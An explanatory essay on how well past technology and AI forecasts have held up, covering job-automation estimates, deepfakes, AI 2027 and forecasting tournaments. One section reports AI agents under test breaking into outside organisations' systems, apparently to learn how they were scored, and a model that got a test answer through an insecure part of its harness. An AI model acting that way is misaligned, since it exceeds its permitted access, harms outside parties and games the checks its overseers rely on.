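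Pool thought the best forecasters had combined an understanding of the technology with attention to what customers would pay for. Bell and Theodore Vail, who later ran the telephone company AT&T, both did this. They also helped build the network they had predicted, an advantage that outside forecasters would not have. They were mostly successful in forecasting how people would use the telephone. Forecasts of how that use would affect farms and cities were much less reliable.

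### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 (a good prediction that had come true) or better. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard.

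The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in the other fields. Albright's explanation is that the technologies underlying computers and communication had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and continued to do so; forecasters had no similar trend to extend for hibernation.

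Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive on time. He finds support in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or 17% to 83%. If these were less likely, each of the first hundred should have had a probability above 83%. Someone who gives 100 events a 92% chance each, and sees 45 of them happen, has a Brier score of about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener might have objected to being scored this way, since they also said the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

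### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the forecast horizon made a statistically significant difference. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1980 for 1990 had to come true between 1987 and 1993.

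By this rule, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of forecasts for eleven years or more did, even though the rule allowed a wider margin for longer horizons. Events arrived early about as often as late. Forecasts about computers did better than most, as in Albright's study, and so did forecasts about robots, though Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data. An earlier report on the project by Carie Mullins found that people who extended quantitative trends predicted timing better than people who relied on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

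Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a far higher figure for forecasts made even further ahead. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. At least four from a group of ten senior US Army scientists judged each statement. A statement scored 1 if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete working system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally, and could score a fraction for partial success. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

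Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from differences in how the studies scored forecasts. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and an army began using it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would have counted the forecast as a success because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure for being too pessimistic, because their rule required the drone to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

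Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats. Their list includes pairs of forecasts that contradict each other, so about one in each pair will count as a success whatever happens. For example, one forecast was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, and another was that no ground or air platform would have such guns.

They did not count technologies that appeared unpredicted, although they consider such failures as serious as false predictions. They also did not score adoption or impact, because these depend on markets, politics and wars as well as on the technology. Their result is encouraging for capability forecasts, especially in information technology, but it does not show whether the forecasters foresaw how the weapons would change warfare.

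Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, so it later commissioned Mullins to repeat the work of Fye and colleagues with longer horizons. The resulting 2018 study treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when some event would first happen, which often gives odd results. For example, someone predicted in 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. If cars had first reached that figure in 1985, the forecast could count as a failure even if they still averaged 28 in 2000. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

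### Twenty-five years of world politics

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked people to estimate the probabilities of events up to 25 years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers after the last 25-year period had ended. Some questions were about whether a particular country would declare itself a nuclear power after at least one test. Others, asked only in 1997, were about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The nuclear questions come close to a forecast of technology use, because the bomb already existed and the uncertainty was about which countries would adopt it.

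The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Averaged over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). Someone who knew in advance how often such changes would happen, and gave that percentage every time, would have scored about 0.08. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage, though both groups beat the same kind of baseline, which was about 0.13. Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

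*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock's group, reports that when specialists forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, they ranked a country that did above one that did not about 97% of the time. Generalists did so 89% of the time. The paper suggests that the forecasters were unusually gifted and the questions fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance", and the period turned out to be calm. Their results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they give little reason to expect similar success with a new and fast-changing technology.

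The 1997 forecasters also gave probabilities for nuclear war within ten years. Proliferation specialists averaged 5% and the others 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred, they would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 to 0.73 (lower is better). A good record on ordinary events is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's estimate for a rare catastrophe is accurate.

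### Why the scores teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts on Open Philanthropy's behalf and concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that it was hard to learn much of value from them. The most obvious obstacle is vague wording. According to a 1964 forecast, a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

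Even precise forecasts can be hard to judge. Sometimes nobody has collected the data needed to check them. Mullins found two sources for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but they disagreed substantially and one of them started at age 15. Marking forecasts only as right or wrong can also hide good ones. A 1972 forecast said carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, but predicting no change from 1972 would have missed by about four times as much.

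Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and there is usually no baseline for judging their accuracy. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which people in 1981 predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur over the next thirty years and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. But if most specific developments fail to occur, each of the nine predictions that something would not happen had a better than even chance of being right.

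Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. Even in the best-known exercises, the organisers seem never to have checked the results. They also didn't randomly assign forecasters to methods, so when one method scores better than another, the cause may be the people who used it or the questions they chose.

Even well-kept forecasting records can be hard to interpret, because accuracy depends partly on which questions were chosen. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had scored 743 forecasts that its staff had made about its grants. It found no clear relationship between the forecasts' accuracy and how far ahead they were made. But staff may have made long-range forecasts mostly where the answer seemed fairly clear, so this does not show that the distant future is as easy to predict as next year.

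### Two readings of the futurists

Holden Karnofsky takes a favourable view of the record in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer people who thought such long-range claims never deserve attention. He asked the small firm Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, and that fame had little to do with whether their predictions came true.

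Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and scored the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. With ambiguous cases left out, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers Heinlein's record bad but Asimov's impressive, because many of Asimov's predictions were far from obvious.

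The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one he examined had a poor record. He put Patrick Dixon's accuracy at 10%, Ray Kurzweil's at 7% and Michio Kaku's at 3%, and found several others' predictions too vague to score. He thought they applied one or two big ideas to every subject and did not learn from their mistakes.

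Kurzweil's central idea was that progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and attributes much of the worldwide rise to countries that were catching up.

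Luu found some people with better records, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time, and he attributes their success to deep knowledge of their subjects. But he acknowledges that he picked them from memory because he already thought they had done well, so the comparison is weak evidence that their knowledge was the reason. Wise found that knowledge of the particular field made no difference. Luu's best performer, the economist Bryan Caplan, was right 100% of the time, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, which again shows how much a score depends on the question.

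Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they looked at different people. People may become famous as futurists by making bold claims, which are more likely to fail. Karnofsky and Luu also differ in how generously they score. Both cover Kurzweil, whose results vary widely with the scorer. A widely repeated article credited him with 127 correct or "essentially correct" predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu checked the list that the article cited and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other projects, which scored predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They found that about as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, and that nearly three of his predictions for 2019 were false for every one that was true.

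The larger disagreement is about what a forecaster has to achieve. Karnofsky thinks that if people's non-obvious predictions come true 40–50% of the time, they deserve to be taken seriously, even if their makers were far too confident. He admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. Luu wants to know which methods someone could rely on to plan for the next few decades, and he objects to forecasters who repeat a method that has already failed. A prediction with a 45% chance of coming true can be very useful if the person acting on it does not believe the chance is 95%.

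### Are effects harder to foresee than capabilities?

Arb's data give some support to Wise's finding. Karnofsky reports figures for all of each writer's predictions, and separate figures for predictions about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting the second from the first gives the score for predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| Writer | Correct about capabilities | Correct about economy or culture |
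|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did better on capabilities than on other predictions. Together they were right about 51% of the time on capabilities and 35% of the time on the rest. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* describes the same pattern, as an impression from wide reading. In its account, futurists have judged fairly well what would be feasible, though they often expected it too early, but they have shown little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which products would sell.

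Part of this gap would be expected even if effects were no harder to judge than technologies. A prediction that videophones will empty offices comes true only if videophones arrive and people then stay at home. If 51% of predicted technologies arrive, and the predicted effect follows in 69% of those cases, then only 35% of the predictions about effects come true, even though the forecasters would have judged effects better than technologies. This calculation is only illustrative, because many of the writers' predictions were about technologies that already existed, but it shows why a lower success rate alone doesn't prove that effects are harder to judge.

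A fairer test would use conditional forecasts, scoring predictions of effects only for technologies that did arrive. Pool's study of the telephone, which comes closest to this, suggests that effects are still harder to foresee than the technology itself, at least when they depend on more than how people use the device. But it covers only one technology. Much of the good reputation of capability forecasts also comes from computing and communications, where forecasters had steady trends to extend. In Albright's other fields, fewer than about half of the forecasts of the technology itself came true.

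All these studies also probably make people look better at foreseeing effects than they were, because researchers can only score predictions that somebody made. Nobody in 1930 predicted that the CFCs in refrigerators would thin the ozone layer. That was the most serious effect of CFCs, but none of these studies would count the failure to foresee it as an error.

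## Which forecasts about AI's effects can already be checked?

Forecasts of AI's effects on economic growth and total employment mostly concern future years, so they cannot be checked yet. Other predictions, about particular jobs, misuse, and the pace of AI research, can be checked because the dates they were made for have passed. When one of these predictions failed, the forecaster may have misjudged what AI could do, who would use it and for what, or how people and institutions would respond.

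### Half of all jobs

In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Journalists often reported this as a forecast that machines would take nearly half of all jobs.

At a workshop, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, judging whether the best equipment of the day could do the work given enough data. Frey and Osborne then fitted a model relating these labels to nine traits of each occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and those with a probability above 70% employed 47% of workers.

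Frey and Osborne set no firm date, only "perhaps a decade or two", and said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. They left wages, regulation and public resistance out of the calculation. Many readers mistook their forecast of technical capability for a forecast of its impact.

Read as a forecast of automation's impact on jobs, "The Future of Employment" (2013) has done badly so far. US payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The paper's model gave accounting and auditing a 94% probability of being automatable, but the number of accountants and auditors grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to nearly 1.6 million in 2024.

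Frey and Osborne's model has a mixed record as a forecast of what computers would be able to do. It gave writers about a 4% probability of automation and graphic designers about 8%, because Frey and Osborne assumed that originality would be hard to automate. Within ten years, anyone could get passable prose and pictures from a computer. The model gave roofers 90%, but people still do nearly all roofing by hand.

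In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn recalculated Frey and Osborne's figure for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and got 9%. They started from Frey and Osborne's ratings but looked at the tasks individual workers did. People with the same job title often do different things, and many workers in "high-risk" occupations spent part of their time on tasks that machines did badly. The fivefold gap between the two figures comes from rating individual jobs instead of occupations, and neither figure is a count of jobs lost.

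In a 2021 OECD paper, Alexandre Georgieff and Laura Milanez checked what had happened in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They used a later OECD estimate of risk, which also built on the Oxford workshop's judgements. Employment had grown in every country, but by only 6% in the occupations at high risk, against 18% in those at low risk. So the ranking of occupations contained some information, even though the headline number was a poor guide to total employment. It is less clear how much information the ranking added, since economists already knew that routine jobs were growing more slowly than others, and a forecaster who extended that trend might have done as well.

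### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read medical images better than radiologists do.

The website AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks prominent predictions, marks this one as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Its news page, *The Wire* (2026), cites an August 2026 article in *Knowable Magazine* which found that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015.

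Hinton's forecast of what AI could do has held up better than his advice. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their software beat a small panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. But each product typically looked for one or a few conditions in one kind of image, and many did worse on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Mousa cites a survey in which only about half of radiologists used AI.

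The advice also depended on how much work there would be for radiologists, which Hinton did not forecast. According to Mousa, radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Doctors also tend to order more scans when scans become quicker to read, as they did when hospitals replaced film with digital images, and this extra demand can offset a large gain in speed.

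Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. He may yet be right about the direction, but timing mattered most for the decision he was advising on. A new American medical graduate needs about five years to qualify as a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, they would have had almost no new ones from about 2021, when they were struggling to fill posts.

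### A language model held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

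By then OpenAI had some evidence on each part of its fear. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's news stories an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could adapt the model to write propaganda for several ideologies. So the model could do what OpenAI feared, at least for short texts. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and had only seen people discussing misuse on public forums.

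GPT-2's limited usefulness to propagandists is a likelier reason nobody misused it than the decision to hold the model back. Its longer texts drifted off topic, and running it took some technical skill, while people willing to write spam were cheap to hire. Holding it back might explain the lack of misuse only until November 2019, and other researchers had built and published similar models before then.

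The kind of misuse that OpenAI described in 2019 did appear, but several years later than it expected and with far better models. In May 2024 the company reported that it had closed the accounts of five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which had used its models to write comments and articles. It judged that none of them had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. That judgement comes from the company that sold them the service, and it covers only the operations that OpenAI caught. Propagandists who ran a freely available model on their own computers would not appear in its figures.

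### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Similar fears returned before 2024, when countries with about half the world's people held elections. In January the World Economic Forum published a survey of experts who ranked misinformation and disinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. A few days later thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

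Later studies found few such cases and little sign that they mattered. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI-generated media in that year's elections, collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not intended to deceive. For instance, a candidate who had lost his voice might use a synthetic one. Where the makers did intend to deceive, Kapoor and Narayanan thought they could have produced something equally misleading without AI, at little cost. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 viral AI-generated items across the British, French and European elections and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major elections.

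The forecast about capability was correct, since convincing fake voices had become cheap to make. The forecast about use was partly correct. The weakest assumption was about voters, because people mostly share political falsehoods that fit what they already believe, and a low-quality fake can fit those beliefs about as well as a perfect one.

There are two reasons to treat these findings with caution. Researchers can count only the fakes they see, which leaves out private messages, and they have no good way to measure a small effect on votes. The forecasts may also have helped prevent what they predicted. American regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited calls less than three weeks after the New Hampshire case, many states passed laws on election deepfakes, and AI companies blocked requests for pictures of candidates. Nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without the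 warnings.

In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, almost all of them of women who had not consented. Experts were worried about elections, but a forecaster who only assumed that this pattern would continue would have identified the harm that did grow, as schoolchildren began to make such images of their classmates.

Forecasters with good records on AI made the same mistake about propaganda. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls nearly all of it correct, though the blog's author is not a neutral judge because he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027. The few errors the post lists include the timing of American limits on chip exports, which came more than a year earlier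 than Kokotajlo predicted, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes a co-author of AI 2027 conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

### Grading AI 2027

That next scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, described in detail how a fictional company might automate its own research in 2027 and soon have machines far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland accepts that so much detail made the story less likely to come true, but thinks specific hypotheses are still worth setting out.

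In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first part of the group's own scenario with what happened. These are some of the predictions it graded.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
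| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For each quantity, the authors compared the actual rate of change with the scenario's. The scenario had the SWE-bench score rising 13 points from 72%, but it rose 2.5 points, about a fifth as fast. Over all the quantitative predictions, they put the actual pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged by category to keep computing from dominating the result. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

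They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They had predicted, for example, that AI assistants able to order a meal or edit a spreadsheet would arrive in mid-2025 but struggle to win many users, and this happened. They had also predicted that coding agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that companies would find uses for them anyway. These predictions are harder to score than a revenue figure, and the people who made them did the scoring. They admit that one, a description of how companies train their models, was already true when they published it.

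In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%. It had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which had gone badly, and some of those about computing power, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that the world had caught up with the scenario by that much.

The August grading is more useful for the kinds of error it records. The scenario's account of early 2026, which was about automated coding, was close. Its account of the middle of the year was less accurate, and both misses were about how governments and the public would respond. As far as the authors could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects and given them its full support, although the scenario was roughly right that Chinese models would be six months behind. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey chosen to measure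 this showed no increase, though the authors suspect it was a poor measure.

The scenario's central prediction, that AI would speed up AI research, has been the hardest to grade. In February the authors thought it was behind schedule, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario. One of them told Second Thoughts that the very low grade was due more to this revision than to slow growth since. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up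 less than a 4% chance.

Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it would help competitors. Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that the length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. The two findings concern different companies and different quantities, so both could be correct. But if specialists cannot agree on whether a forecast about the present has come true, that is a reason to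 give somewhat less weight to the forecasters' confidence about next year.

### AI agents that broke out of tests

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered the computer systems of outside organisations while companies were testing the agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests that were set up wrongly.

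People had foreseen this kind of event. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a system trained to get a high score might get it in ways its designers never intended. In 2024 OpenAI described a small case in which a hacking test failed to start, and the OpenAI model taking it got the answer through a badly secured part of the system running the test. *AI 2027* also said that agents trained to write code and browse the web would make good hackers.

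The forecasts were much less clear about timing. The scenario describes a model in January 2027 that might be able to break into servers and copy itself onto them if it escaped. That is more than the agents of 2026 are known to have done. No prominent forecast seems to have given a year in which an AI would break into another company during a test. A forecaster who extended the trend in hacking skill might have come close to predicting what agents could do, but to predict when a break-in would happen, they would also have needed to know how carefully companies would isolate their tests.

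Forecasters did worst on the details. *AI 2027* focuses mostly on spies who steal a model, and it predicted that by mid-2026 the leading company would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. When the AI Futures Project graded this prediction, it could not tell where AI agents belonged on a scale that ranks human attackers, but it noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against such agents. The motive in the July case was also odd. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

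*AI 2027* may have been wrong to forecast that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The authors are unsure how to count this incident, since users had partly provoked it.

The companies knew in advance what kind of event could happen. That was enough to justify isolating the tests, and they thought they had done so, but they could not predict from it which part of the isolation would fail.

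### The capabilities that forecasters missed

All the forecasts discussed so far are ones people remember, and memorable forecasts are a poor sample. If a hundred people guess the year of a breakthrough and newspapers quote only the five earliest guesses, those five will probably be wrong even if the hundred are right on average. By its own description, the AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest" predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects many such claims, rates that one "mostly false" and notes that it is hard to judge a system that is brilliant at some things and poor at others.

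Questions fixed in advance provide a better sample. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in particular risks about threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what later happened in AI.

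| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. The mistakes on the four outcomes are related, though, because all four depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to get all of them wrong.

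The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues", partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend baseline.

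Later surveys show forecasters both overestimating and underestimating AI, so the common conclusion that they underestimate it does not hold as a general rule. Participants in a survey about 2025 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would be 88% by December, but it was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that forecasters overshot on benchmarks, but suggests this is little reason for them to change their views. The same participants predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual revenue. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already looked too low.

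### What survives the selection

Several of these cases suggest that people foresee AI's capabilities better than its effects, as George Wise found for the technologies of 1890 to 1940. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that his industry's technological predictions were roughly right but that it was "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". Wolfe points out that company heads may have other motives for softening their warnings about jobs, or may have exaggerated in the first place. The economist David Autor thinks they may have noticed the labour market changing more slowly than they expected, and may also have realised that saying their product would destroy the economy was bad for business.

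Selection alone could produce much of this pattern. The predictions that become famous are of large effects expected soon, and when they fail, the effect is usually the part that was wrong. Sets of forecasts written together by the same people are less prone to this problem, but they contain little about effects. The AI outcomes that were forecast so badly in the 2022 tournament were all capabilities. *AI 2027* was less accurate about the response of governments and the public than about coding, though only on a handful of items, and it slightly underestimated revenue, which is a measure of use.

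The results of other sets of forecasts depend too much on the grader's judgment. The State of AI Report (2026), a survey of the field, publishes ten checkable predictions each year and grades them itself. For those made in 2025, it recorded two hits, three misses and five partial successes, so the success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how the partial successes are counted. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight claims from a well-known 2024 essay predicting that AI would do the work of a researcher by 2027. It counts three as on track and one as wrong, and the other four, including the most important ones, are still undecided.

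There is stronger evidence that forecasters are better at predicting what kind of effect will occur than when. OpenAI warned of machine-written propaganda about five years before it reported catching any, and researchers described the misbehaviour behind the 2026 break-ins a decade before they happened. Hindsight partly explains this pattern, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. But both warnings were published beforehand and were specific enough to recognise. A government that prepared in 2019 for a flood of machine-written propaganda in 2020 would have been years too early, and one that dismissed the danger as imaginary in 2020 would have been unprepared when the operations began.

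## What makes the effects of advanced AI harder, or easier, to foresee?

Forecasters missed smog and the ozone hole even though cars and refrigerants each had one main purpose. The effects of advanced AI may be harder to foresee because one system has uses in every field, can speed up research, and works out for itself how to carry out a task. AI systems also soon score too high on existing tests for those tests to measure further progress. But most of these difficulties are smaller than they first appear, and in some respects AI is easier to forecast than the car was.

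Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields.

### One system in every field

The range of things advanced AI can do makes its effects harder to foresee. The harm from CFCs depended mostly on atmospheric chemistry, but a language model can draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis, write software and keep a lonely person company, so predicting its effects requires knowledge of law, medicine, computing and psychology. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AGI to be useful in virtually every kind of mental work, and think preparing for it will take people from a great many disciplines.

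Effects in different fields can also combine. If people use a technology in 20 fields, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of fields in which a change in one might affect the other. For example, if students write essays with AI, employers may trust degrees less and set their own tests, which applicants may then pass with AI. Most pairs will not matter, but nobody knows beforehand which ones to study.

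Chatbots have already had effects that few people predicted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that most observers were surprised by "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery seems to reinforce a user's delusions. They add that people had warned of mental-health problems from chatbots, by analogy with social media, but had not foreseen what form they would take.

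A complete forecast of AI's effects is hopeless, but a forecast for one field need not be much harder than it would be for a technology with a single use. Electricity and computers are also used across most of the economy, and nobody had to predict all their effects at once. A health regulator can ask only how AI will affect diagnosis, and can consult people who already know about medical liability, training and how doctors adopt new devices. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong because he lacked this kind of knowledge.

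AI differs from electricity in that hospitals, banks and schools increasingly rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one can reach all its users on the same day instead of averaging out.

### Fifty years of discovery in ten

Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, so a forecast becomes less reliable as people make more discoveries before the date it refers to. Suppose that AI helped scientists make discoveries at five times today's pace. A forecast for ten years ahead would then have to survive

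10 × 5 = 50 years

of discovery at the old pace. The discoveries that connected refrigerants to the ozone layer took from 1930 to 1974, and at five times the pace they would have taken less than nine years. In a field where a major discovery comes once a decade on average, the chance of getting through ten years without one would fall from 37% to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

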